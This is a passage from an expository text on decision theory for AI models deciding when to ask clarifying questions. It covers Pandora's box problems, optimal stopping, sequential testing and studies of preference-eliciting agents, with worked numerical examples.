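Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof starts from one of these, the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

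The proof turns each number into a box worth 0, ½ or 1, and adds two special boxes. One special box is expensive to open but has a high index. The searcher would like to leave it until last, so as to take it unopened if everything else is worthless, but should open it next as soon as some box yields ½. The order matters because these two aims conflict. In the best order, the boxes before and after the other special box form the most even split of the original numbers. Finding the best order therefore solves the partition problem. The value ½ is essential, because a fast exact method exists when every box is worth either 0 or 1.

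Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, and Fu and colleagues independently found that the best plan still has a fairly simple form. The searcher opens boxes in a fixed order that ends with taking one unseen. If a box yields a high enough prize along the way, the searcher switches permanently to Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes and no longer considers taking one unseen. In the student's case, the initial order is to visit C, then visit B, then take A without a visit. The initial order is hard to find, but once it is known, the thresholds for switching are easy to calculate.

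Both groups also gave an approximation scheme, a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best value. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of boxes but rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. The better of two much simpler plans always achieves at least half of the best possible value. One follows Weitzman's rule as if inspection were compulsory, and the other takes the box with the highest average value without opening it. The guarantee holds because the best plan's value comes partly from boxes it opens and partly from a box it takes closed, and each simple plan does at least as well as the best plan on one of these parts.

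*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) studies committing policies. The searcher chooses in advance at most one box that it may take but will not open, treats that box's average value as a free fallback, and runs Weitzman's rule on the others. With n boxes there are n + 1 such plans, so the speech has four. Opening any draft under Weitzman's rule is worth 8.2, while committing not to open A is worth 7, B 6.5, and C 8.6, which is the best any plan can do. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always achieves at least 63% of the optimum. Beyhaghi and Cai raised this to 80% for any number of boxes and any distribution of values, extending a 2008 result by Guha and colleagues on wireless channels. No higher guarantee is possible for these policies, but the shortfall is often much smaller than 20%. With schools A and B, for example,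 the best committing policy achieves 2.5625 out of a possible 2.625, or about 98%.

Later research has mostly extended these results to other problems. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) treats a searcher who wants the lowest total of price and inspection costs. Its method randomly labels each item as one to inspect or one to take only unseen, with a probability that depends on that item alone. The expected total is at most a third above the minimum. *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap* (Chawla, Christou and Dang, 2025) improved the guarantee for choosing several options from about 58% to 63% of the optimum. For choosing one option, it still cites the hardness result and the approximation schemes from 2022 as the state of knowledge.

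This hardness doesn't matter much for an assistant with only a few drafts. Ten drafts with two possible values each give 1,024 sets of unread drafts and at most 11 values for the best draft so far, so a computer has to work backwards through only about 11,000 situations. Letting the assistant send a draft unread adds one more action to each situation. The designer should include that action in the calculation, because leaving it out makes the assistant ask for approval it doesn't need.

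### Only one reading is right

The assumption that boxes are independent fails much more seriously. Suppose a user writes "Book a table at Mario's tonight", and Mario's has three branches. The assistant gives the station branch a probability of 0.5, the harbour branch 0.3 and the park branch 0.2. A table at the right branch is worth 10, a table at the wrong one is worth nothing, and each question subtracts 1 from the total. The user has exactly one branch in mind, so these readings exclude one another.

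Booking the station branch without asking is worth 5. The assistant could instead ask "Do you mean the station branch?" and, after a "no", ask about the harbour. A second "no" leaves only the park, so two questions are always enough. This plan is worth 9 half the time and 8 the other half, or 8.5 on average. The open question "Which branch?" identifies the branch in one step and is worth 9.

Now treat the branches as independent boxes, each holding 10 with the probability given. Their indices are 8, 6.67 and 5, and the formula from the previous section puts the value of Weitzman's plan at

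0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 6.67 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 5) = 5.35

Yes/no questions improve on acting by 3.5, but this estimate puts the improvement at only 0.35 because it ignores how a "no" changes the other probabilities. If the user doesn't mean the station, the chance of the harbour branch rises from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas treating the branches as independent boxes keeps it at 0.3. Exactly one branch is right, but independent boxes also allow a 28% chance that none is and some chance that several are.

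If the assistant followed Weitzman's plan in the real conversation, it would ask about the station, the harbour and the park in turn and earn 8.3, which is more than the estimate. This is 0.2 less than the best sequence of yes/no questions would earn, because the assistant asks about the park after the user has already ruled out everything else. If the assistant can act on a box without opening it, the plan drops that last question and matches the best sequence, but its estimated value under the independent model is still only 5.7.

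In this case, assuming independence gives the right order of questions but the wrong decision about whether to ask at all. With a penalty of 2 per question, an assistant that assumes independence books the station branch immediately, for an expected value of 5. Asking yes/no questions would have an expected value of 7, and asking the open question would have one of 8. Such an assistant guesses too often, even when its probabilities for the individual readings are correct.

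### Yes/no or open questions

The example favours the open question because it assumes both kinds of question take the user the same effort. The yes/no plan uses one and a half questions on average, so it is better if an open question takes more than one and a half times the effort of a yes/no question. That could easily be true for someone who is driving and can say "yes" but can't look at a list of branches.

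Yes/no questions are also sensitive to order. Starting with the park branch instead of the station lowers their value from 8.5 to 8.2, because a "yes" that ends the conversation becomes less likely. And they depend on the assistant's list being complete. If Mario's opened a fourth branch last week and the assistant doesn't know about it, it will book the park after two answers of "no". A user who is asked "Which branch?" can name the new one.

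The wording of a yes/no question matters more when a request has more possible readings. If Mario's had eight equally likely branches, asking about them one at a time would take 4.4 questions on average. If four of them were north of the river, asking whether the right branch is north of the river and then halving the list twice more would take three. If each question reduces the payoff by 1, the two approaches are worth about 5.6 and 7. In the Pandora's box problem, opening a box corresponds to asking about a single branch, so no box corresponds to the question about the river.

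### What theory offers when boxes are correlated

Researchers have studied a version of the problem in which the boxes' values depend on each other. A scenario lists the value in every box, and the searcher knows how likely each scenario is. The restaurant request has three scenarios, each with a value of 10 in one box and 0 in the other two.

*Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) gave the first approximation methods for this version. It compared them with the best plan that fixes the order of the boxes in advance and decides only when to stop. A plan that can also change the order as it learns can do far better, but the paper showed that no efficient method can come close to such plans by learning from sampled scenarios. The value in one box might encode which box is the right one, and a limited set of samples could not reveal the code.

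Weitzman's rule still gives an approximate guarantee when the boxes are correlated. In the version studied, the searcher wants to minimise the total of the inspection costs and the price of the chosen box. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) showed that applying the rule directly keeps this total to at most 4.43 times that of the best fixed-order plan, compared with 9.22 times for earlier methods. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) lowered the factor to 4 with a different method, and no fast method can improve on 4 unless P = NP. A list of related work in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) includes no later result on correlated boxes.

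A factor of 4 is too loose to help the assistant with the restaurant. Suppose a booking at the wrong branch has a cost of 10. If the assistant must check a branch before booking it, the best order has an average cost of 1.7. The guarantee would therefore allow a plan with an average cost of 6.8, which is worse than the 5 from guessing without asking anything. Bansal and colleagues report that no factor can be guaranteed when the searcher maximises value minus cost, as in Weitzman's original problem. When the best net value is close to zero, a small mistake can lose almost all of it.

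The easiest practical repair is to recalculate the indices after every answer. Scully and Terenin describe this approach in Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches for the best setting of a system and each trial takes a lot of time or money. Similar settings give similar results, so the boxes are correlated. After each trial, the program updates its predictions for all the other settings, then applies the index as if the remaining boxes were independent. In the experiments that Scully and Terenin reproduce, this method matches or beats most competing methods, though nobody has yet proved how close to optimal it is.

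The updated index reflects what the assistant has learned, but not what the next answer will reveal about the other options. In the restaurant example, this is enough to choose the questions well. After the answer "not the station", the harbour's index rises from 6.67 to 8.33, and after "not the harbour", the assistant is certain of the park and can book it. Deciding whether to ask the first question still requires a separate calculation, because the independent model undervalues that question.

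### An answer is not a prize

In Weitzman's problem, opening a box gives the searcher a reward they can take, but most clarifying questions only give the assistant a better idea of which action to choose. Suppose now that draft A is a solemn speech and draft B a comic one, and that the user is equally likely to want either style. A user who wants comedy has a 40% chance of loving B and a 20% chance of loving A. A user who wants solemnity has an 80% chance of loving A and no chance of loving B. Averaged over both kinds of user, A still succeeds 50% of the time and B 20%.

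If the assistant may only show drafts, its best plan is to show B, then A, and then hand over C. This plan is worth 8.84. If the assistant first learns which style the user wants, it can show only the suitable draft and fall back on C. That plan is worth 10.6 with a user who wants comedy and 8.2 with one who wants solemnity, for an average of 9.4. The question "Should it be funny?" is therefore worth up to 0.56, and answering it takes the user far less effort than reading a draft. But if the question is treated as a box, it contains no prize. If asking costs 0.25, the box's index is −0.25, and an assistant following Weitzman's rule will never open it.

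Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, study a model with the same structure, in which the boxes are independent once the searcher knows which of several scenarios is true. They point out that once the searcher has identified the scenario, the remaining problem is Weitzman's original one. Their searcher has to learn the scenario by opening boxes. An assistant can often divide its work into the same two stages, but it can ask the user about their taste directly before showing drafts.

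The optimal decision tree problem matches questions like these more closely. Exactly one of a list of hypotheses is true, and the aim is to find it with the least effort on average, using tests that each take a known amount of effort and choosing each test in light of the earlier results. If the hypotheses are readings of a request and the tests are questions, the halving strategy for the eight branches is a solution. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues proved that correlated Pandora's box problems are nearly equivalent to decision trees with equally likely hypotheses, so a good method for one gives a good method for the other. Their best fast method comes within a factor of the optimum that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of scenarios. They left open whether a fast method could achieve a constant factor.

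A decision tree continues until only one hypothesis is left, while a searcher with boxes stops on finding a good enough prize. An assistant can stop when further answers are unlikely to change its action enough to matter. Suppose the user only asks when Mario's closes tonight, and all but the airport branch of its eight branches close at eleven. If a correct reply is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each question subtracts 1, replying "eleven" at once is worth 8.75. Asking "Do you mean the airport branch?" first is worth 9. Identifying the exact branch by halving is worth only 7, because it takes three questions and most of the answers don't affect the reply.

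Asking the best-looking question each time is simpler than planning a whole tree of questions. An assistant loses little by choosing greedily in this way when the benefits of questions are adaptively submodular, meaning that the expected benefit of a question never grows as other answers come in. A question that isn't worth much now then won't become valuable later. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues mention an existing method for decision trees with unreliable tests that relies on a problem of this type.

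The answer to one clarifying question is often worth more once another has been answered. Suppose a user wants a flight to London but hasn't said whether to fly on Friday or Saturday, or into Heathrow or Gatwick. All four combinations are equally likely, and booking the right one is worth 10, while the others are worth nothing. Booking now is therefore worth 2.5 on average. One answer raises that to 5, and the other then raises it to 10, so the second answer adds twice as much as the first. If each question costs 3, neither is worth asking by itself, but asking both is worth 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the 2.5 from booking now. Information gain doesn't show this pattern, because each answer removes exactly one bit of uncertainty. This makes information gain easier to optimise, but it ignores the stakes.

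The assistant could also put both flight questions in one message. If 2 of the 3 units come from the interruption and 1 from answering, a single message costs 4 instead of 6, and the plan is worth 6. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding problem, in which the searcher opens several boxes at a time and pays a setup cost for each batch. The paper is motivated mainly by generating many language-model answers in parallel, not by questioning users. It rules out most of the simple strategies one might try and proves that even approximate solutions are hard to find in general. For two or three questions, an assistant can still compare every combination directly.

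### Choosing a method

A designer can test these conditions before writing any code by considering how the assistant's estimates for the other options would change if a check went badly, such as when the user rejects a draft or answers "no". If the estimates would stay about the same, the options are close to independent and an index is safe. If they would change a lot, the assistant needs a method that tracks its whole belief. An index also requires the check to reveal the worth of a finished option, not just help to choose between actions.

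| What a check reveals | Suitable method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The worth of one finished option, and little about the others | Reservation indices, also comparing plans that take one option unseen | Drafts in a style the user has already chosen |
| The worth of one option, and a good deal about the others | Indices recalculated after each answer | Drafts for a user whose taste is unknown |
| Which of many readings the user means, when each needs its own action and mistakes cost about the same | A decision tree that divides the probability evenly | Eight branches of a restaurant |
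| Something that bears on several actions, or on mistakes of very different cost | Direct calculation of the value of information | Two people called Sam, one of them a client |

The direct calculation is the most general of these methods, and the others are shortcuts for when it would take too long. With three readings and a few possible questions, a designer can work backwards through every sequence of questions and answers. The calculation must allow for more than one question, or it will miss pairs like the date and the airport.

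One request may also need different methods at different stages. For the wedding speech, the assistant should directly calculate the value of asking about style, because no index can represent that question. Once the user has answered, the remaining drafts' chances of success no longer depend on each other, so the assistant can use Weitzman's rule to decide which one to show.

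## Deciding how many questions to ask

As in the London flight example, two questions can be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone. An assistant therefore has to value a question partly by the further questions it makes worthwhile. Optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop gathering information and decide, gives an exact way to calculate that value.

### The equation for asking again

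After each answer, the assistant faces the same choice as before: it can act or ask something else. Only its belief has changed. Let V(b) again be the expected value of the best action under belief b, and let W(b) be the value of holding that belief when the assistant may still ask questions. Then

W(b) = max { V(b), max over q of [ −c(q) + Σ P(y | q, b) W(b_y) ] }

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that could follow it. V(b) is the value of stopping to act. The square bracket is the value of asking question q: the assistant incurs the cost c(q), receives answer y with probability P(y | q, b), and updates its belief to b_y. The outer maximum is the larger of the value of acting now and the value of asking the best question. W appears on both sides because the assistant may ask again after the answer. The formula for a single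 question has V(b_y) where this one has W(b_y).

The equation treats the belief as a complete summary of the conversation. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's online textbook on optimal stopping, gives the general principle that a stopping rule can ignore everything except a process's current state if the payoffs and the process's future depend only on that state. Here the state is the belief, so the order of the user's answers makes no difference. If a question burdens the user more when it comes soon after another one, the state must also include when the assistant last asked.

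The assistant can solve the equation by working backwards from the case where it knows both details. The flight is worth 10 if the date and the airport are both right, and each question subtracts 3. With both answers, W is 10. With one answer, booking is worth 5 and asking for the other detail is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so W is 7. At the start, booking is worth 2.5 and asking is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so the assistant should ask. There are only nine possible beliefs here, because each detail is either unknown or known to have one of two values. Ten such details would give 59,049 beliefs, which a computer can still handle easily.

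### Looking only one question ahead

One-step lookahead replaces W(b_y) with V(b_y), as if the assistant had to act right after the answer. In the flight example, this gives asking the first question a value of 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 2.5 expected from booking immediately. The assistant therefore books a flight that has a one-in-four chance of being right, and loses 1.5 on average compared with asking both questions. It makes this mistake whenever a question costs between 2.5 and 3.75. Below 2.5, the first question is worth asking on its own, and above 3.75, even asking both questions isn't worthwhile.

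An assistant that uses one-step lookahead can stop too soon or start with the wrong question, but it never asks when it should act. W is never less than V, because the assistant can always act instead of asking another question. So if a question is better than acting under one-step lookahead, it is still better when later questions are taken into account.

Looking two questions ahead would find the right plan for the flight, but it fails in the same way when more details are uncertain. Suppose the assistant must also get the cabin class right, which has two equally likely values, and each question costs 2.5. Acting at once is worth 1.25, asking one or two questions is worth 0, and asking all three is worth 2.5, so an assistant that looks only two questions ahead would act at once and miss the best plan.

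*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of Ferguson's textbook, gives a condition under which looking one step ahead is enough. A stopping problem is monotone if, once one-step lookahead favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage, whatever the assistant learns. Suppose the problem is monotone, the assistant may ask at most ten questions, and one-step lookahead favours stopping now. It would then also favour stopping before the tenth question, so the assistant would never ask the tenth. That makes the ninth question the last one, and the same argument rules it out, and so on back to the first. The result extends to conversations without a limit if imposing a long enough limit would barely change the value. This holds here because every question has a cost and the task has a finite value.

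Suppose a user orders a cake without giving the flavour or icing colour. Each detail again has two equally likely values and each question subtracts 3, but getting a detail right is worth 5 whether or not the other is right. The expected value is 5 if the assistant guesses both details, 4.5 if it asks about one and 4 if it asks about both. One answer doesn't change the value of asking about the other detail, so this problem is monotone and the assistant is right to guess. A designer can therefore rely on one-step lookahead when each detail improves the result by itself, but not when one wrong detail spoils the whole result, as in a booking or a payment.

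### Answers that may be wrong

Answers can be wrong because users misread questions or tap the wrong name, or because voice assistants mishear replies. In the two-Sams example, a reliable answer is worth 6, but one that is right 80% of the time, whichever Sam the user means, is worth only 1.6. The assistant will hear "the colleague" with probability 0.68, which raises its confidence in the colleague from 0.8 to 0.94 and makes messaging him worth 8.24. It will hear "the client" with probability 0.32, which lowers its confidence in the colleague to 0.5. Either message is then worth −5, so it should do nothing, which is worth 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.68 × 8.24 = 5.6, which is 1.6 more than the 4 expected from acting at once.

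The entire gain of 1.6 comes from the option to message nobody. If the assistant had to message somebody, it could do no better than message the colleague after either answer, so the question would be worthless. An assistant that simply believed the answer would also gain nothing, because it would message the right Sam 80% of the time, the same as by guessing.

| Chance that the answer is right | Value of asking "Which Sam?" | Best action after "the client" |
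|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Message the client |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | Message the client |
| 0.9 | 3 | Message the client |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | Do nothing |
| 0.65 | 0 | Message the colleague anyway |

An error rate of 5% removes a quarter of the question's value, so a designer who assumes perfect answers will make the assistant ask too often.

The assistant can also ask again. If the errors are independent, each answer of "colleague" multiplies the odds in favour of the colleague by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each answer of "client" divides them by 4. The odds start at 4 to 1. If each question subtracts 1 from the payoff, solving the Bellman equation shows that the assistant should keep asking until the odds reach 16 to 1 in favour of either Sam. After a first answer of "client", it should now ask again instead of doing nothing. This plan takes 1.9 questions on average and is worth 6.3, compared with 4.6 for asking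 exactly once. If each question subtracts 0.5, the assistant should continue until the odds reach 64 to 1. One-step lookahead also fails here. It rules out asking when a question subtracts more than 1.6, although asking until the odds reach 16 to 1 is better than acting without asking for subtractions up to about 2.2.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this procedure in the 1940s as the sequential probability ratio test, partly for inspecting manufactured goods. The tester keeps a running ratio of how probable the observations are under each of two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower bound. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. For an assistant, the bounds depend on how much a question burdens the user and how much harm a mistake would do.

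An inspector can draw a fresh item each time, but the assistant has only one user to ask. Someone who misunderstood "Which Sam?" will probably misunderstand it again. If the second answer always repeats the first, it shouldn't change the odds. Showing the recipient's address before sending is a better second check, because a user who misread the question may still notice a wrong address.

### Stopping when the answers tell the robot too little

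Robotics researchers have used a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the value of the task. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a robot that learns how a person wants it to move by showing them two possible movements and asking which is better. The robot estimates how much weight the person gives to features such as speed and distance from obstacles. It asks the question with the highest information gain minus cost, and stops when this difference is negative for every question. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) suggests that the cost could reflect how long the question takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret.

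The information gain from a question equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in choosing it. Subtracting the person's uncertainty steers the robot away from hard questions. An older method, volume removal, favors questions based only on how unpredictable the answer is to the robot. A robot using it might ask whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and a choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in simulations and 12 people using a physical robot, and the participants found the information-gain questions easier.

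Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that the stopping rule maximises total information gain minus total cost. Several questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. So if every question's cost exceeds its information gain, the same is true of any set of questions. But this argument covers only sets that the robot fixes in advance, and a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer.

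Suppose a user is equally likely to be planning a dinner or a picnic, and has one of four equally likely menus in mind for it. The assistant can ask "Dinner or picnic?", ask about the dinner menus, or ask about the picnic menus. A user asked about the wrong event's menus picks one at random. At the start, each question provides 1 bit of information. Once the assistant knows the event, the right menu question provides 2 bits. If the burden of each question offsets 1.1 bits, the rule stops at once, even though asking about the event and then the right menu would provide 3 bits and offset only 2.2. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which extends the robot's method, keeps the stopping theorem but states that information gain is not adaptively submodular, so choosing the best question each time carries no guarantee.

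A more serious weakness is that bits don't measure what is at stake, as the example of the two Sams showed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a message will go to someone who must not see it, which would be 210 worse than sending it correctly. Removing that doubt provides only 0.08 bits but avoids an expected loss of 2.1. Now suppose the user is equally likely to want either of two fonts, and the wrong one causes a loss of 0.1. Removing that doubt provides a full bit but avoids an expected loss of only 0.05. If the two questions are equally burdensome, an assistant that chooses questions by information gain will ask about the font first and may never ask about the recipient.

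Information gain can also favour questions whose answers change nothing, like the earlier one about speaking to Sam. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner may try to learn the exact rewards in situations it already knows to avoid. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial remedy. The designer chooses a measure of agreement between possible sets of preferences, such as whether they rank movements in the same order. The robot then asks the question that should bring the remaining possibilities closest to agreement. Once they all agree, further questions have no value, even if the exact weights are still unknown. This method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning preferences that carried over to new settings.

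Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule on 100 simulated users, after using another 100 to set the penalty for asking a question. The robot stopped close to the point where accumulated information minus the penalty was highest. The rule is designed to maximise that quantity, so the test doesn't show whether the robot stopped at a good time for the person.

### Guessing from what similar users want

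A user's preferences are often correlated, so an assistant can learn about many of them from one answer. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study how many questions an assistant should ask when it can guess the remaining preferences. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to include each of n sights in a holiday. Each user is one of two types, the first with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α. The first type starts with "no" to everything and the second with "yes" to everything, then each preference flips independently with a probability p below one half.

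The assistant knows α and p but can't ask for the user's type. A traveller may not want to reveal their finances, for example, or may not know which type they are. Instead, the assistant asks about k individual preferences and guesses the other n − k. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

U = n − k − B

A question therefore carries the same penalty as a wrong guess. Asking about a preference just to get that one right is never worthwhile, because a guess carries no penalty unless it is wrong, and it is right at least half the time. A question is worth asking only if it reveals enough about the other preferences to make up for its penalty.

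Park and colleagues prove that the assistant should infer the more likely type and fill in every remaining preference with that type's usual answer. Suppose the types are equally common and n is 10. Without a question, the assistant expects 5 correct guesses. After one question, it assumes the other nine preferences match the answer, and each does with probability (1 − p)² + p². The expected utility is 9 if p is 0, 7.4 if p is 0.1, and 5 if p is one third. So one question is worthwhile if p is below one third. Above that, users depart from their type so often that one answer is a poor guide to the rest.

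If 90% of users belong to one type, the assistant can guess well without asking. Park and colleagues find that in this case, with three or six preferences, it should ask no questions, whatever the value of p. With 30 preferences, there is more to gain from asking, and a second question can be worthwhile when p is moderate and one type is somewhat more common than the others.

In this model, a user's answer about one preference indicates their type with an error rate of p. Park and colleagues choose the number of questions, k, before the conversation starts, whereas Wald's test lets the number depend on the answers. With 30 preferences, equally common types and p at 0.2, the best fixed number is three, which gives an expected utility of 19.9. An assistant that keeps asking until one answer leads the other by two asks 2.9 questions on average and has an expected utility of 20.7. It asks fewer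 questions when a user's answers agree and more when they conflict.

### Users with unusual preferences

Maximising average utility can leave a minority badly served. Suppose there are six preferences, and 90% of users want "no" for all of them while the other 10% want "yes" for all of them. If the assistant asks nothing, the majority get a utility of 6 and the minority get 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everyone gets 5. An assistant that maximises the average therefore doesn't ask. This saves most users one question but gets all six preferences wrong for the rest, even though the assistant's probabilities are correct.

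Park and colleagues consider a different objective, the average of U^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary average, and higher values give more weight to badly served users. At γ = 0.5 it amounts to averaging the square roots of U. In the example, that average is 2.24 with one question and 2.20 without, so asking is better even with this mild aversion to inequality. When γ is above 0, the assistant may also hedge by guessing "yes" for some preferences and "no" for others, so that it gets everything wrong for fewer users.

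When individuals can depart from their type, the best number of questions, k, can first rise with aversion to inequality, γ, and then fall back to zero. In the extreme case, only the worst-off user counts. Some user will disagree with every guess and get a utility of 0 however many questions the assistant asks, because each question lowers their utility as much as it raises it. The variety of results across users also doesn't rise steadily with γ, because an assistant that asks less has less reason to treat users differently.

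If a question lowers utility by less than a wrong guess does, each question leaves the worst-off user better off. Park and colleagues tested this case on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, treating each person's top two as the kinds they wanted. A decision tree chose which kinds to ask about, and the program guessed the others from the answers. Each question reduced utility by 0.3. Average utility didn't rise above its starting level until the third question and peaked at four, so an assistant that considered only the effect of the first question would have asked none.

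The best number of questions rose to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10. Asking all ten gave each person a utility of exactly 7, while asking four gave a higher average but favoured people with common tastes. The experiment supports the prediction that the right number of questions depends on how much the designer cares about inequality. But the answers came from stored rankings, so nobody answered carelessly or lost patience, and every question was equally burdensome for every user. A designer would also have to know how preferences vary across the population, and small groups' preferences are the hardest to learn.

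### Answers the assistant can use again

An answer can keep its value after the task ends. Someone who prefers aisle seats on one flight will probably prefer them on the next. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, a study of web agents, give the example of a preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 each time. Over four uses, the answer brings 0.20 and repays its cost. The value of asking is

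expected gain, summed over all future tasks − cost of asking

If every use brings the same gain, the agent should ask when it expects more uses than the cost divided by the gain, which is three here. Judging the question by the current task alone ignores later uses of the answer, which is the error of one-step lookahead on a longer scale. Changing preferences raise the number of uses needed. If preferences have a 20% chance of changing between flights, and an outdated answer is worth nothing, the agent needs five flights instead of four for the expected gain to exceed the cost.

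Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates this sum. For each unknown preference, it calculates how much an answer would improve its choices on sample tasks, and multiplies this by the number of such tasks it expects. It then subtracts the cost of asking and a charge for the risk of disclosing personal information. They tested it on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent at the start. The tasks were of 16 kinds, including booking flights and arranging meetings. These are the averages over ten tasks:

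| How the agent decides what to ask | Questions | Task utility | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Asks everything it may | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Counts the gain on the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Counts the gain on future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Knows the answers and the future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking every question left users worse off than asking none. The agent that considered future tasks outperformed the one that considered only the current task by 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage grew with the number of tasks, from about zero for one task to 0.175 for twenty. Over twenty tasks, 34.4% of the hidden preferences that were worth asking about, and not too burdensome to ask about, justified a question only because the answer could be reused. The agent that considered only the current task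 learned 5.1% of these preferences, and the agent that looked ahead learned 80.3%. Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, looking ahead raised utility by 0.26 after subtracting the burden of asking.

Learning more of these preferences isn't always better. The agent that knew the answers and the future tasks learned only 44.9% of the preferences and still achieved the highest utility, so the agent that had to estimate was asking about too many. Its forecasts of each user's future tasks didn't measurably help, since assuming that all kinds of task were equally likely worked just as well. The simulated tasks may have been too regular for a forecast to help, and Wang and colleagues used only one small language model, Qwen3-8B.

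The fully informed agent never needed to learn this kind of preference before the first task that used it. A question about seats is worth asking when the agent counts future uses of the answer, but the agent can wait to ask until the user books a flight.

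## Looking for the answer, asking early and sharing one person's attention

An agent that doesn't know which seat a traveller prefers may not need to ask. If the traveller chose the aisle on the last six flights, the agent can find that in the booking records. But searching takes time, and the records may not contain the answer. The agent can also work first on parts of the task that don't depend on the seat. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Hanzhao Wang, Shengjie Liu and Zhengchao Wang calculate when an agent should search, work or ask, and how this changes when several agents share one user.

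### When to stop searching and ask

In their example, an agent buys supplies for a manager. It must choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time, but the manager hasn't said how long delivery may take. Earlier orders may record the limit. In each period, the agent can either search those records once or do one unit of other work, such as adding shipping charges to each supplier's price. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The task is complete when the agent has finished the other work and knows the limit.

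Let p be the probability that the records contain the missing detail, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. Each failed search makes it less likely that the detail is there at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The denominator is the chance that k searches fail, and the numerator is the chance that k searches fail and the next one succeeds. Opening one of Weitzman's boxes always reveals its prize, so there is no reason to open it twice. Here a search can fail, so a second one can be worthwhile, though less so than the first.

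The model combines a cost c for each search with the three drawbacks of asking described earlier: a delay cost w for each period before the task is complete, a submission fee κ for sending a question, and an answer fee η for a reply. If the agent finds the detail before the manager replies, it withdraws the question and avoids the answer fee. The Bellman equation from the previous section gives the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

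Suppose the agent has no other work, w and η are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The records contain the detail with probability 0.6, and if they do, a search finds it half the time.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records contain the detail | Chance that the next search finds it | Ask now if the submission fee is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
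| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 46.13 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 93.07 |

The agent should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The first cut-off comes from comparing asking now with searching once and then asking if the search fails. Searching first raises the other expected costs by 0.48, because the manager gets the question a period later. It also has a 0.3 chance of making the question unnecessary, so the two plans have the same expected cost when the fee is 0.48/0.3 = 1.60.

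Once the agent has sent the question, it can't recover the submission fee, so the fee no longer matters. While the manager is away, another search is worthwhile if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

The bracketed term is what a successful search saves, which is the answer fee and an average wait of 1/a periods. It equals 3 here, so the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed, whatever the submission fee was. An agent with a submission fee of 1.5 therefore asks immediately and searches while it waits. An agent with a submission fee of 60 searches six times, asks, and then waits without searching.

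Language models also ask less when a question seems more burdensome. In a test from *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a supervisor 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was critical, and a busy executive 0.22 when it could manage without the detail.

### When searching cannot replace asking

Agents often keep searching when only the user can resolve an ambiguity. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each need several steps of web research. In each question, one to three steps are ambiguous, for instance because a description fits several people or products. If the agent asks about an ambiguity, a simulated user gives it a clue.

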